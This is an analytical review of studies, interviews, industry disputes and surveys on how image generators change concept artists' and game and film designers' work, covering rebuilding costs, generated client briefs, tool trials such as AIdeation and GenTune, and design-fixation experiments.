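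An AI-generated image that looks almost finished may still need much more work than it appears to. Casey found AI-generated concepts useful for testing whether people liked an idea, but artists then had to rebuild everything in 3D and texturing software, which added work later in production. Another artist, Ellis, complained that generators "bake everything together", so artists can't adjust one element separately. Supervisors often ask for small changes, and conventional layers let an artist make them separately, for example by darkening the fog in a scene without altering the boats.

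The game studies contain similar cases. According to Ternar and colleagues, generated backgrounds varied more than generated characters and needed more correction before an art team could import them, which is a particular problem for environment designers. Shields and colleagues, who built an educational visual novel, found that managing generated assets took as long as making art traditionally. Begemann and Hutson spent ten days developing a game and could produce good 2D concept art, but struggled to turn it into usable 3D assets.

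Some of these faults, such as extra fingers, are now rare. The need to rebuild paintings in 3D will probably last longer, because even a much better painting isn't a 3D model.

These accounts also show that the time saved by generating images and the time lost to repairs often fall to different people. An art director might save two days by generating the harbour instead of briefing a concept artist, while a 3D artist might lose three days working out how the walkways connect. The art director could then truthfully report a saving even though the project had become slower. Ternar and colleagues found this pattern across their ten studies, with time savings common in early prototyping but often lost during integration into the game.

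The tools create new work, including writing prompts, preparing images to train models, and checking the output. Visual effects artists must also keep confidential material out of public systems, which Casey, an interviewee, called "a hard rule". Remy, another interviewee, used open-source tools on a local machine to keep control of the inputs. Ternar and colleagues recommend that teams also keep a history of edits and record why they accepted each image. This would make mistakes easier to trace but add work, probably for the artist.

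The need to interpret vague notes, such as a request to make a shot "cooler but warmer", has hardly changed. Ellis estimated that this made up half the job. An artist who knows the director, the story and earlier discussions about colour can make a reasonable guess at what such a note means.

### Faster exploration and lost discovery

All 14 Finnish interviewees saw producing more in less time as a strength of image generators. A visual effects lead compared writing a prompt to consulting thousands of artists, and valued the ideas that nobody on the team would have had. Some people deliberately wrote vague prompts, hoping to be surprised. They found the tools' randomness useful, though it might exasperate them when they needed a specific result.

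Some environment designers complained that AI output was too similar, and one kept seeing the same stereotypes. Ternar and colleagues likewise describe a risk of "aesthetic flattening", in which games come to look alike because their makers rely on similar generated material.

Both accounts could be true. The visual effects lead compared the pictures with what the team would have thought of, while the designer compared them with each other. A generator could give an art director an idea for a drowned harbour that seems fresh, and give much the same idea to art directors at five other studios. Interviews with one person at a time are a poor way to detect this, since nobody sees what the other studios received.

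Conventional research can also produce similar designs. Another designer, asked for three versions of an Aztec village, found that the architectural references on Pinterest all looked similar. With little time to look elsewhere, they submitted three villages that were "somewhat alike". A busy artist's realistic alternative to a generator may be the first page of an image search, so it would be unfair to compare the generator with lengthy archival research.

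The argument that generators reduce discovery is based more on how people work than on how the pictures look. A designer who searches for slipways may learn that fishermen once hauled boats up with a capstan, and then put a capstan in the middle of the harbour. Someone who starts with a finished picture has less reason to do that research. Some of the Finnish artists felt that generators took away the most rewarding part of their work. The narrative designer found it more "heartbreaking" to hand over an idea the closer it was to the core of the concept. Ternar and colleagues reviewed game jams, which are events where people build games in a short time. In one of them, some participants felt a weaker sense of authorship over what they had made with ChatGPT.

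This evidence shows that some people lost enjoyment and a sense of ownership. It is harder to tell whether the designs suffered, because artists can't report ideas they would have had during research they didn't do. People also differ over which tasks they would like to give up. Almost half of the Finnish group thought that generators could free time for more fulfilling work, but a lead who wants to see the result quickly and an artist who likes sketching won't agree on what that work is.

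### What a small sample can establish

A few interviews can be enough to identify a mechanism. If one art lead generates images because the artists are too busy, the same may happen in other studios with few artists and tight schedules. A questionnaire that asked only whether people used AI would miss the reason. Similar accounts from different workplaces make a mechanism more credible, as with the rebuilding that both game developers and visual effects artists describe.

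Small samples are also fairly good at turning up common practices. Suppose that researchers choose n artists at random and that everyone who follows a practice mentions it. If a share q of all artists follow it, the chance of hearing about it at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 14 interviews, the researchers have a 96% chance of hearing about a practice that a fifth of artists follow, but only about a 51% chance of hearing about one that 5% follow. So if no one mentions a rare problem, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

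Estimating how common a practice is takes many more people than these studies interviewed. Nine of the 12 designers (75%) in *AIdeation* used generators at work. Even if they had been a random sample of all environment designers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 95%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers found the designers through personal referrals and by writing to studios.

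Selection bias can also distort opinions. Most of the Finnish interviewees were impressed by image generators or interested in them, and all had chosen to spend an hour discussing the subject. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* and found that most strongly opposed using generative AI. The dates, occupations and countries differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the enthusiasm of 14 people in Finland doesn't represent the views of artists in general.

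Predictions about hiring need the same caution. One Finnish art director thought a studio that once hired five concept artists might now need two or three. The chief executive in the group said she would always pay a human over a machine. Both spoke within months of the tools' release, and the researchers did not check later whom either had hired.

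## Directors and clients who bring generated images

Some art leads in the Finnish interviews generated pictures because explaining an idea in words would have taken too long. Directors and clients now do the same, so the artist they hire may start from a picture that already looks finished.

A brief in words leaves most of the design open. Ten concept artists asked for a flooded port that smugglers have rebuilt on stilts will draw ten different ports. If the director types the same words into an image generator and sends the artist the result, the image already has a camera position, a time of day, a palette and a style of roof. The artist can't tell from the picture which details the director chose and which the generator added. For example, a lighthouse may be on the left because the player has to approach from the right, or the generator may have put it there by chance.

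Artists ordinarily treat whatever a written brief leaves out as theirs to decide, but a generated image has no such gaps because every part of the frame has to contain something. The artist can ask which parts matter, and a good client will know. But a client who has been looking at the image for a week may have grown attached to details that nobody chose.

Ordinary references cause less of this trouble because clients usually leave the artist to combine them, whereas in a generated picture the software has already done so. A client who sends five photographs usually wants something different from each, perhaps the fog in one and the roofs in another.

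A generated image may also combine things that don't fit together. In a picture of a port, a walkway might pass in front of one post and behind the next, or a stair might climb to a blank wall. Fog and dusk make such faults easy to miss, and the client may show the picture to investors or a publisher before an artist has looked at it closely. The artist then has to explain that the approved design won't work. If the client had described the port in words instead, the artist would have worked out the walkway while drawing it, and the client would never have seen the impossible version.

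### The dozen game concept artists

The website This Week in Videogames asked a dozen video game concept artists about generated references. Their experience ranged from independent games to the largest studios. All of them said that AI image generation had made their work harder, even when clients or colleagues used the images only for reference, according to Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier*.

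The Scottish art director Paul Scott Canavan reported that more and more clients generate an approximation of what they want and then ask for "something like this". He said the practice "absolutely invalidates the entire creative process" and makes the job harder and more frustrating. Clients hire concept artists to work out what a place should look like. If a client generates an answer before that work begins, the artist is left to copy it, correct it or argue with it.

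A result of twelve out of twelve depends heavily on how a journalist finds people to interview. Suppose half of all concept artists find generated references a hindrance and half find them a help. A journalist who picked 12 artists at random would have about one chance in 4,000 of hearing only complaints. But if the artists who find the references a hindrance are ten times as likely to agree to an interview, they make up ten-elevenths of the volunteers, and the chance of 12 complaints rises to about one in three.

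The tenfold difference is hypothetical but not absurd. Artists who are angry with their clients have a reason to talk, while those who like the tools have seen others criticized for saying so in public. The volunteers in the Finnish study, however, tended to favor the tools. Neither the interviews nor the study shows what proportion of artists have had Canavan's experience, which would require a survey. The interviews are better evidence of how a generated brief causes trouble, because Canavan describes a particular request from clients and explains what is wrong with it.

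### Larian and the case for generated references

The interviews followed a public argument about Larian, the Belgian studio that made the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3*. On 16 December 2025 Bloomberg published an interview with Larian's chief executive, Swen Vincke, about the studio's next game, *Divinity*. Plunkett (2025), in *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made*, quotes the passage that started the argument. Bloomberg reported that Larian had been "pushing hard" on generative AI and that its staff often used AI tools to explore ideas, fill out presentations, develop concept art and write placeholder text, though none of this would appear in the finished game. Vincke acknowledged some resistance inside the studio but thought everyone was now "more or less OK" with how it used the tools.

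Vincke answered the criticism the same day, saying that Larian had 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. He denied having said that the studio used AI to develop concept art, and in the passage Plunkett quotes, those words are Bloomberg's paraphrase. He said artists used AI tools to explore references, "just like we use google and art books", and, very early in ideation, to make rough outlines for composition, which they later replaced with original concept art.

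The case for exploring references this way is fairly good. When an image search fails, as it did for the "internet world" brief in *AIdeation*, a generator at least produces something to react to. An artist who generates the picture also knows the prompt and can throw the result away. Canavan's clients, by contrast, have already chosen the picture and want to see it again in the finished work.

The comparison with Google and art books fails when artists need factual references, because a photograph of a fishing village on stilts is evidence that such a village stood up and a generated image is not. Plunkett objects on different grounds in an opinion piece hostile to any use of AI. He argues that artists draw on experience when they look at paintings, photographs or the weather, that generated images offer no inspiration because they are "stolen and amalgamated", and that the point of art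 is the process of working through ideas.

Using a generated image as an outline for composition seems harder to defend as mere reference. Artists use thumbnail sketches to decide where the large shapes go. An artist can repaint all of a generated harbour and still keep the placement of its large shapes, its horizon and the path the viewer's eye follows. The artist RJ Palmer made a similar point in a reply that Plunkett reproduces, arguing that a studio that uses AI to generate ideas to explore is using AI in its game.

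A former Larian environment artist (identified as such in GamesRadar+'s *Baldur's Gate 3 director hits back at Divinity AI controversy*) wrote that they had loved working there "until AI", and that the studio's artists did not need AI's help to have ideas. The post shows that at least one artist objected, but neither a former employee nor the chief executive can speak for all 72 artists.

The full interview transcript, which Bloomberg released after Vincke's reply, makes Larian look less like a studio trying to save money on artists. Vincke had not yet seen AI speed things up. According to GamesRadar+, he also said that Larian had around 30 concept artists, more than he gave in his post, and that it had bought a small concept art firm while other companies were cutting concept artists because of AI. The studio was also trying out generated assets in level designers' block-outs.

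Larian changed its policy in January 2026. In a Reddit Q&A, Vincke said the studio would not use generative AI tools during concept art development, so that nobody could dispute the origin of the art. Video Games Chronicle's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing* also reports that other departments would keep experimenting with the tools, because Vincke believes that trying more versions of an idea leads to better gameplay and less waste. Any model that generated creative assets for a finished game would have to be trained on data that Larian owns.

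Vincke gave public confusion as the reason for dropping generated references, and did not say that they had produced worse designs. Giving them up was probably easy for his studio, which had seen no large gain in efficiency from AI. It would be harder for a client who can't afford a concept artist for the first week of a project.

### Scorsese and the Art Directors Guild

The next large dispute began in early June 2026, when the film director Martin Scorsese announced that he was advising Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the image generator FLUX. He also appeared in a promotional video for the company, in which he gives instructions for a picture of a wintry town in Eastern Europe, according to PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026).

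In his statement on Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*, Scorsese describes FLUX as a way to communicate. He has drawn his own storyboards for 70 years and says he has always had trouble conveying what he sees in his head to the cast and crew. With FLUX, he says, he could share it "more clearly and efficiently" with the production designer, art designer and cinematographer, "for them to build on". He tested it on one scene and says it was creatively freeing and saved time in pre-production without any loss of quality or craft. He compares it to his earlier use of 3D in *Hugo* and of software that made the actors look younger in *The Irishman*.

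The Art Directors Guild, which represents almost 3,000 storyboard artists, illustrators, set designers and others in American film and television, replied on 9 June. In a statement printed in full in The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*, the guild accused Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" who helped make his best-known films. It objected that he was promoting a program to do work that its contracts reserve for its members, and that this "circumvents the input" of art directors, illustrators and production designers. It also objected that such programs depend on copyrighted pictures, which their makers have "likely scraped from the internet" without consent or payment.

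The copyright objection would apply equally if no one lost a job, for example if a director used FLUX for a picture that no artist would otherwise have drawn. However, the guild qualified its claim with "likely", and its statement gives no evidence about FLUX's training data in particular.

The guild's objection about jobs is harder to apply to Scorsese, because he says he draws his own storyboards. If FLUX replaces only his own drawings, no storyboard artist has lost that work. But a generated frame contains more design than a director's rough sketch. A few lines can show that the camera looks down a street towards a church. A generated frame of the same shot also shows how wide the street is, what the houses are made of, how steep the roofs are and where the light comes from, which the production designer and concept artists normally decide. Scorsese expects them to build on the picture,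 while the guild thinks the picture has already bypassed them, and both could be true of the same production.

One of Scorsese's remarks in the video supports the guild's complaint more strongly than his written statement does. He describes making a film "in your private room, in a way", and then translating the picture to a crew of 50 or 100. The director would then discuss the design with the crew after making the picture. TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* reports that he also says in the video that planning with AI would mean "less wear and tear on the crew". A clear plan can spare a crew wasted work, but it helps the art department less if it includes a town that the department would have designed differently.

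Scorsese also had a commercial connection to the company. Blistein's *Absolute Cinema?*, citing the New York Times, reports that he became a partner and adviser in 2025, a year before the announcement. TheWrap, citing the same newspaper, adds that he met Black Forest Labs through BroadLight Capital, an investment firm co-founded by his manager, Rick Yorn. Black Forest Labs' page calls him an adviser and does not mention pay or shares. The connection doesn't make his account of the test false, but a promotional session with the company's staff is a much easier trial than use in a working art department.

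It is also unclear how much he has used FLUX in a production. The headline on Blistein's article says he used it to storyboard his next film, but TheWrap says it is unclear whether he used it on *What Happens at Night*, the film he was then making.

Scorsese's representatives did not immediately answer TheWrap's request for comment. *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* (Piwoński, 2026) reports that Scorsese's team later arranged a private telephone call with the guild's president, Dina Lipton. They reportedly stressed his long and good relations with film crews and said he had not meant to belittle their work. The talks then stalled, and a planned further meeting did not take place. Piwoński took this account from the film site World of Reel, which took it from the gossip column Page Six, so the details may be wrong.

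### When a picture explains more than words

Scorsese thinks generated images help people understand each other, and some of the Finnish leads used them to pitch ideas. Most of this praise comes from people who send the images. They can see that an image resembles what they had in mind, but they can't easily judge how the recipient will interpret it. Casey, the visual effects artist in the study by Narayan and colleagues, is a partial exception, because Casey valued generated concepts as a way to test an idea despite the rebuilding that followed.

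Both groups may be describing their own experience accurately. A picture saves time when it prevents a misunderstanding and costs time when the artist has to work out what it means. Suppose that a misunderstood brief wastes r hours of sketching, that a picture lowers the chance of a misunderstanding from a to b, and that the artist spends u hours sorting the picture's deliberate features from its accidents. On average, the picture saves time if:

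(a − b) × r > u

In a hypothetical project where a misunderstanding wastes 16 hours and the director's picture lowers the chance of one from 50% to 20%, the picture saves an average of 4.8 hours. The project gains almost 2 hours if the artist spends 3 hours sorting out the picture, but loses more than 3 if the artist spends 8. The director may notice only the drop in misunderstandings, because the artist does the sorting.

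A director can quite easily keep an artist from treating incidental details in a generated image as decisions, either by saying that only the light matters or by sending four contradictory pictures instead of one. A rough picture may work better than a polished one, because the artist is less likely to mistake a blurred shape for a decision about roof tiles. The director can also send the prompt with the picture, so the artist can see what the director asked for.

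The value of a generated image also depends on how clearly the director or client already pictures the scene. A director who has imagined it for years, as Scorsese presumably has, may be able to reject 30 generated towns before recognising the right one. A client with only a vague idea is more likely to accept the first attractive result and then believe it was what they had in mind all along. Such clients probably gain most from a concept artist's exploration, which a generator makes easier to skip.

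### Revisions, deadlines and fees

When a client brings a generated image, they can compare the artist's sketch with it side by side, and every difference looks like a mistake, even one that makes a staircase usable. The artist may need an extra round of revisions just to explain why a walkway moved. With a written brief, the client is still forming the idea, and a surprising sketch can improve it.

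Generated images can also cause problems with deadlines. The artist still has about as much construction and detail to work out as before, but a client who made a nearly finished-looking picture in a minute or less may assume that it only needs tidying up.

How a client's generated image affects an artist's income depends on the contract, because any extra work it causes is unpaid under a fixed fee but billed to the client under an hourly rate. In an invented example, an artist normally charges a fixed £1,200 for a design that takes 30 hours, or £40 an hour. A client with a generated picture argues that the exploring is done and offers £900. The artist spends 20 hours on the design, 6 on working out how the port in the picture could stand up, and 6 on extra revisions, and so earns about £28 an hour. At an hourly rate of £40, the same 32 hours would cost the client £1,280, which is more than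 the original price.

Artists with plenty of work can charge for the extra hours, limit revisions or decline to work from generated images, but those who need the commission may not be able to. Canavan and the other interviewees described harder work, but Creative Bloq's account of the interviews doesn't give fees or hours, so it doesn't show how often clients ask for a discount.

### Authorship and proof of human work

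When an artist paints "something like this" for a client, it is hard to say whose design it is. The client typed a sentence, the generator arranged the harbour using patterns from other people's pictures, and the artist made it buildable. Scorsese speaks of sharing what he is visualising, as though FLUX had only transferred a picture from his head. The guild sees the work of unpaid artists in the same picture. The question matters to concept artists because they find work by showing portfolios, which are supposed to show how they think, and a repainted composition does that only partly.

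Viewers also want to know whether an artist used AI, and they can be quick to accuse. In December 2022 moderators of Reddit's main art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a book-cover painting that they took for AI work, although Moran offered to show them the working file. Accused artists have to show that they didn't use AI, usually with a layered file, early thumbnails or a screen recording. Concept artists on unreleased games and films often can't publish any of these, because confidentiality agreements cover the sketches as well as the finished design.

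Such evidence is also better at showing who did the painting than where the idea came from. An artist could copy a generated composition by hand and produce a flawless set of layers. Another artist who has never opened an image generator may deliver a design that resembles AI output because the client's reference was generated, and the artist takes the blame if the client doesn't disclose this.

Larian's January policy deals with this better than demanding proof from individual artists does, because it covers the development of the concept art as well as the final picture. A studio that wants to make the same promise about outsourced work would also have to apply the rule to its own briefs. Otherwise its art director could brief a freelancer with a generated image of a harbour and then ask for proof that the freelancer's work was human.

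## Experiments and trials with professional designers

Artists who say in interviews that an image generator saved them time can only estimate how long the job would have taken without it. Experiments address this by giving designers similar tasks with and without the tool, or by giving different tools to different groups. But most of the tasks last less than an hour, and when the participants are working concept designers, they have usually rated the results themselves.

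### How AIdeation works

Wang and colleagues built AIdeation, a tool for early ideation, after interviewing environment designers about their difficulties with prompts and references. The designer types the brief in ordinary language, uploads a picture, or does both. The language model GPT-4o then writes eight design ideas, each under six headings: theme, contents, art style, lighting and atmosphere, colour palette, and camera angle. Each idea has a "creative score" between 0 and 1, with higher scores meant to produce less obvious ideas. The image generator DALL-E 3 then makes a picture of each idea. This takes about 30 seconds.

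When the designer picks one of the ideas, AIdeation lists its elements as keywords beside the picture. Clicking a keyword runs an ordinary image search that returns 50 results. A designer who likes a roof in a generated harbour can learn the name of that kind of roof and look at photographs of real ones. The keywords come from the written description, so details that DALL-E 3 added to the picture have no keywords.

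The designer can also merge one of these photographs with the design. A vision model captions the photograph, GPT-4o incorporates the caption into the description, and DALL-E 3 generates five new versions. Typed instructions work in much the same way, and the designer can use a finished living room as the starting point for a matching kitchen. Because every change is made through the text description, DALL-E 3 regenerates the whole scene each time, which probably explains why one designer found that the layout kept changing when they wanted to keep it.

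### Thirty minutes on a Mayan observatory

Sixteen professional environment designers, with 1 to 12 years' experience, compared AIdeation with their usual methods, which could include Midjourney. Six of them had also taken part in the earlier interviews. Each designer worked on two briefs, a Mayan observatory with a planetarium and a Tibetan meditation research centre, using AIdeation for one and their usual methods for the other. The researchers varied which brief and which method came first.

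The designers had 30 minutes per brief to collect at least three sets of references, without sketching. Two designers had tried a 40-minute version that included sketching, but neither could finish it, and they reported feeling "extremely stressed" because such work normally takes a day.

Afterwards, the designers rated their preference from 1 (strongly for their usual method) to 7 (strongly for AIdeation), with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.56 for creativity and 5.44 for producing varied ideas efficiently. Breadth of exploration scored 5.19, depth 5.00 and flexibility 4.93. The quality of the ideas scored 4.31, a difference from neutral that could be due to chance. The designers had no clear preference for either method on how quickly they could gather references or how useful the references were. After a strict correction for the 14 comparisons made, only the results for creativity and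 for producing varied ideas efficiently would remain statistically significant.

Two features of the study favoured AIdeation. The researchers asked designers to ignore the time spent waiting for images when they rated efficiency, although some still complained that scrolling through Pinterest was quicker. No outsiders judged the results, because the researchers thought the collections of references too difficult to compare. The ratings are good evidence that professionals felt more creative with the tool, but an art director might not have preferred the references they collected with it.

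Results also depended on how designers used the tool. One designer who worked quickly and loosely had 16 main references after four rounds, while another who spent a long time wording instructions had six after eight rounds. Designers used to other image generators tended to try to get one exact picture, and three of the 16 participants barely finished because of this.

### A week in four studios

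Eight of the designers then used AIdeation for a week on commercial projects at four studios. They had rated it about as highly as the full group had, so they were not an unusually enthusiastic subset. They recorded how long the work took and estimated how long it would have taken with their usual methods.

| Studio | Work | Time with AIdeation | Estimated usual time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
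| Visual effects | 3 environments | 1.5 days | 2 days | −25% |
| Art outsourcing | 1 mountain scene | 5 hours | 4 hours | +25% |
| Large game studio | 3 environments | 2 days | 5 days | −60% |
| Side-scrolling game studio | 5 environments | 6 days | 14 days | −57% |

Both game studios valued AIdeation most when their designers didn't know where to begin. One designer had spent two days on a steel bridge without a satisfactory design, and AIdeation gave her the elements she needed after two refinements. The outsourcing studio already had a clear brief, so its designers had less to explore. They spent most of their time trying to make the generator's output match the brief, and their client preferred the look of Midjourney.

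The percentages depend on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AIdeation. If the side-scrolling game studio's work would have taken 10 days rather than the estimated 14, the saving falls from 57% to 40%. Midjourney and Pinterest also made up more than half of the visual effects studio's tool use that week, so AIdeation can't account for all the time saved there.

The four studios generated 1,092 ideas and used 60 of them according to the paper's text, or 70 according to its table, which is roughly one for every 16 to 18 pictures designers looked through. The designers complained that compositions were symmetrical, that first attempts were overcomplicated, and that the whole picture changed when they wanted to remove one object. A participant in the earlier comparison thought AIdeation covered 70–80% of what was needed to communicate with a client, and wanted control over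 lighting, atmosphere and camera angle for the rest. Current generators handle many of these edits much better than DALL-E 3 did.

Two studios kept using AIdeation after the trial. The visual effects studio made six scenes in two weeks on one project and estimated that it saved about 40% of the time. The side-scrolling game studio made 22 scenes in six weeks. It couldn't measure any time saved because its deadline was fixed, but the designer's team leader was impressed by the quality. That studios kept using the tool on paid work is more convincing than a questionnaire, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tool. The large game studio, which had reported the biggest percentage time saving, was not one of the two, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

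### Editing images and planning animation

Designers also need to change a generated picture when a client asks for something different. *GenTune* (2025) describes a tool for this that shows which words in the prompt produced a selected part of the image. Fifteen professional environment designers and five students each made four changes to a ready-made picture. They took 9.2 minutes on average with GenTune, 26% less than the 12.5 minutes they took with a comparison system. The study timed the work but again relied on the designers' own judgment of the pictures' quality.

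Three designers at two studios then used GenTune for three days. One finished a job in two hours after expecting it to take eight. The same designer had to generate more than 20 images to get a giant robot into a layout the client had already approved, because adding it through the prompt changed too much of the structure. Both studios kept using GenTune and had made over 40 environments with it by the time the paper appeared.

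Wang and colleagues built AnimAgents to support all of animation pre-production, from the first idea to the storyboard. The user gives instructions to a "core agent", a language model set up as a project manager. It passes each task to one of four other agents, which specialise in ideas, scripts, designs and finished art, then checks the results. These appear on a separate board for each stage. The boards keep earlier versions, so a director can return to a previous version of a character or revise one part of a story without regenerating the rest.

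In the controlled comparison, 16 animation professionals had 40 minutes to take a short film from an idea to styleframes, which are pictures that set the look of the finished film. They did this once with AnimAgents and once with a single chatbot that used the same language and image models. The comparison therefore tests a way of organising AI tools and can't show whether using them is better than working by hand. Participants took an average of 34.4 minutes with AnimAgents, about 13% less than the 39.6 minutes they took with the chatbot. If 40 minutes was a firm limit, most people using the chatbot must have run out of time, and the real difference could be larger.

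Participants rated AnimAgents higher for coordination, consistency and keeping track of material. They saw no clear advantage in creative control or in settling on a useful direction, and some said the chatbot gave them more ideas. The researchers had told participants that the final results would be rated, but the paper reports only the participants' own ratings and recommends using outside reviewers in future studies.

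The message logs, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, show that with AnimAgents, requests for corrections fell from 40% of messages to 30%, while instructions about the workflow or overall direction rose from 10% to 22%. This fits the Finnish artists' description of their work as directing software.

Four animation professionals also tried AnimAgents on their own projects for a week. A director at a commercial studio, working on a one-minute laptop advertisement, produced several storyboards in a day instead of a week. He said not every frame was usable, but they were more than enough to show the client. A director developing an original series found the visuals too inconsistent and the plots lacking in cause and effect, and said that for unusual styles AI was "at best a bonus reference, not a production asset". The other two, freelance 3D animators who normally rushed or skipped scripts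 and storyboards, made them with AnimAgents.

### Design fixation

Design fixation is the tendency to stay close to an example one has seen. In a 1991 study, David Jansson and Steven Smith showed some designers a sample solution before they started work. Those designers produced about as many ideas as the others, but their ideas looked more like the sample.

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues applied the same method to image generators in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024). They recruited 60 people with some experience of visual design, mostly through university noticeboards and student clubs. Everyone saw a sample robot with 14 distinctive features, then had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as possible for a friendly chatbot. Twenty people worked unaided, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use Midjourney as it was in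 May 2023. Two raters who didn't know the experiment's aims counted how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch.

A typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the sample's 14 features when people worked unaided, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney, according to figures converted from the researchers' statistical model. Both kinds of picture pulled people towards the sample, and the difference between them was small and uncertain. People also produced fewer and less varied sketches with Midjourney than unaided, and fewer and less varied still with image search. Originality fell slightly with Midjourney.

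Later papers have described the result from Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues as worse for image generators than it was. *Inkspire* (2025) says their study found that people using the generator had fewer and less varied ideas than people using image search, but the study found the reverse. *FocusGen* (2026) makes a similar comparison with "traditional inspiration sources".

The prompts help to explain the fixation. They averaged three and a half words, 57% of them mentioned a robot or chatbot, and many repeated adjectives from the brief. Midjourney returned humanoid robots 44% of the time. Some participants avoided copying the sample robot but copied the generated images instead, which the researchers call "fixation displacement". One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces, all close to the generated images. These sketches scored low for fixation because they shared few features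 with the sample robot, so the score does not measure this kind of copying.

Xia, Qi and Jin (2026), in *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education*, ran a similar comparison and got a partly contrary result. They gave 45 industrial design students 160 minutes to design a wooden toy that would exercise older people's minds. A third worked without tools, a third used Pinterest and a third used Midjourney. Ten experienced industrial designers scored the sketches without knowing which group had made them. They rated the Midjourney group highest for originality but lowest for usability and feasibility, where the Pinterest group came first.

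The study by Xia and colleagues isn't a strict replication, because they didn't give students a sample design and each student submitted one developed concept instead of many quick sketches. The experts could therefore find a toy original even if its designer had explored very little, and Midjourney users did try few prompts and rely heavily on single images. For an environment designer, the low feasibility scores may matter more than the high originality scores, since other people have to build from the design.

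Outside judges avoid the bias of people rating their own work, but they don't always agree. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), professional reviewers' scores for the usability of one generator's output ran from 2 to 5. One compared an image to luxury fashion photography, and another called the same image "super heavy". If an experiment has only one or two judges, its results could easily reflect their taste rather than a difference in quality.

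### Professionals and novices

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports two experiments in graphic design that separate coming up with ideas from carrying them out. In the first, design students served as the experts and students of other subjects as the novices. With AI, both groups came up with more creative ideas but took slightly longer. When they turned an idea into a finished design, AI improved the novices' work but not that of the design students, who took 57% longer than design students working without AI. Video recordings showed them revising and redoing more, apparently because the generator's way of working clashed with methods they had already practised.

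Design students are a poor substitute for professionals, so the second experiment used working designers and a newer AI tool on a real campaign to promote a low-income region. Again, the designers had more creative ideas with AI but were slower to execute them. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) also found that AI helped most while people were generating ideas, and that the differences were smaller during development. Similarly, the outsourcing studio in the AIdeation trial lost time on a job where the direction was already clear.

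Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested whether artistic training helps people use an image generator. They compared 50 professional visual artists, active for 22 years on average, with 49 people with similar education but no such experience. Everyone used the same generator and wrote prompts of up to 30 words. They first had to reproduce a picture as closely as possible, then make one as different as possible from another picture.

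The artists did slightly better than the other group both at copying an image and at making something different from it. Software scored the similarity between images, with 1 meaning identical. The artists' copies were about 0.03 closer to the originals, and their pictures in the second task were about 0.02 further away. The two groups were equally good at choosing the best of four results, although the four were often so alike that the choice made little difference. GPT-4o, writing prompts under the same limits, matched the artists at copying and beat them on average at making something different. However, its pictures varied less, and people produced the best individual results.

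No person judged whether the pictures were good, and a picture can differ greatly from another without being useful. Nobody in the experiment could sketch, paint over a result or ask what the picture was for, which rules out most of what a concept artist would bring to the job. The experiment suggests that skill with short prompts alone would give a trained artist little advantage over a client with the same software.

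### From a faster task to a smaller team

If a designer made ten sets of changes a day like those in the GenTune test, saving 3.3 minutes on each would free 33 minutes, or about 7% of an eight-hour day. A studio with 14 such designers could then, in theory, manage with 13, provided it could redistribute the work without missing deadlines and had no other use for the time saved.

In the trials, people soon found other uses for the time they saved. The designer of the steel bridge worked one week of overtime instead of the expected two. The director of the laptop advertisement made more storyboards, and the freelancers added stages they used to skip. At the studio with the fixed deadline, the designer reported better pictures. These gains did not eliminate any jobs.

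The measured tasks are also only part of the job, so the time for the whole job falls by a smaller percentage. The GenTune paper doesn't report how long the 3D team took to set up the robot scene, so the designer's six-hour saving doesn't account for any time the team spent on repairs.

A trial can also miss lost work, because its participants already have jobs and the people a studio decides not to hire don't appear in its results. One designer said that using AIdeation felt like being an art director with several assistants gathering information and proposing ideas. On many productions, junior artists or an outsourcing firm would do that work.

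The studio trials of AIdeation, GenTune and AnimAgents lasted between three days and a week, which is too short to show an effect on employment. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give a tool to some teams and not others for a whole production, then compare the numbers of staff jobs, freelance days and outsourced designs between the two groups.

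## Surveys of artists and game workers

Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people, including artists who refuse to use image generators and artists who have lost their jobs, while studio trials follow a handful of designers for a few days. The rates of AI use reported in surveys range from 15% of professional visual artists to 94% of game studios, mostly because the researchers asked different groups and counted different things as use.

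### Who uses AI in games, and for what

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event, surveys people across the games business with the research firm Omdia. It published two reports in 2026 because it moved the release from the start of the year to the end, as Takahashi (2026) explains in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*. The January report, GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), is based on responses from about 2,300 people, and the November report, GDC's *State of the Game Industry* (2026), on responses from more than 2,600 people in 69 countries.

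Most of the respondents weren't artists. In January, 16% worked in visual and technical arts, compared with 22% in game design and writing and 17% in programming. Others worked in marketing, management or investment. Americans made up 54% of the January sample and 63% of the November one, although GDC had been trying to reach more people abroad.

In November 40% of respondents used generative AI in their work, up from 36% in January, according to GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*. The November sample had a larger share of Americans, which slightly lowered the overall rate. The rate was 44% outside the US, which implies about 38% inside it, so with January's mix of countries the November rate would have been nearer 41%. Chance alone would not usually produce a four-point increase between two random samples of this size, though neither sample was random.

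Game workers who used AI mostly used it for tasks other than making images. Among them, 73% used it for research or brainstorming, 62% to analyse or summarise data, and 56% to write or check code. Only 22% used it to make concept images or work out visual ideas, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026). Just 8% used it to make production art, the images or models that appear in the finished game.

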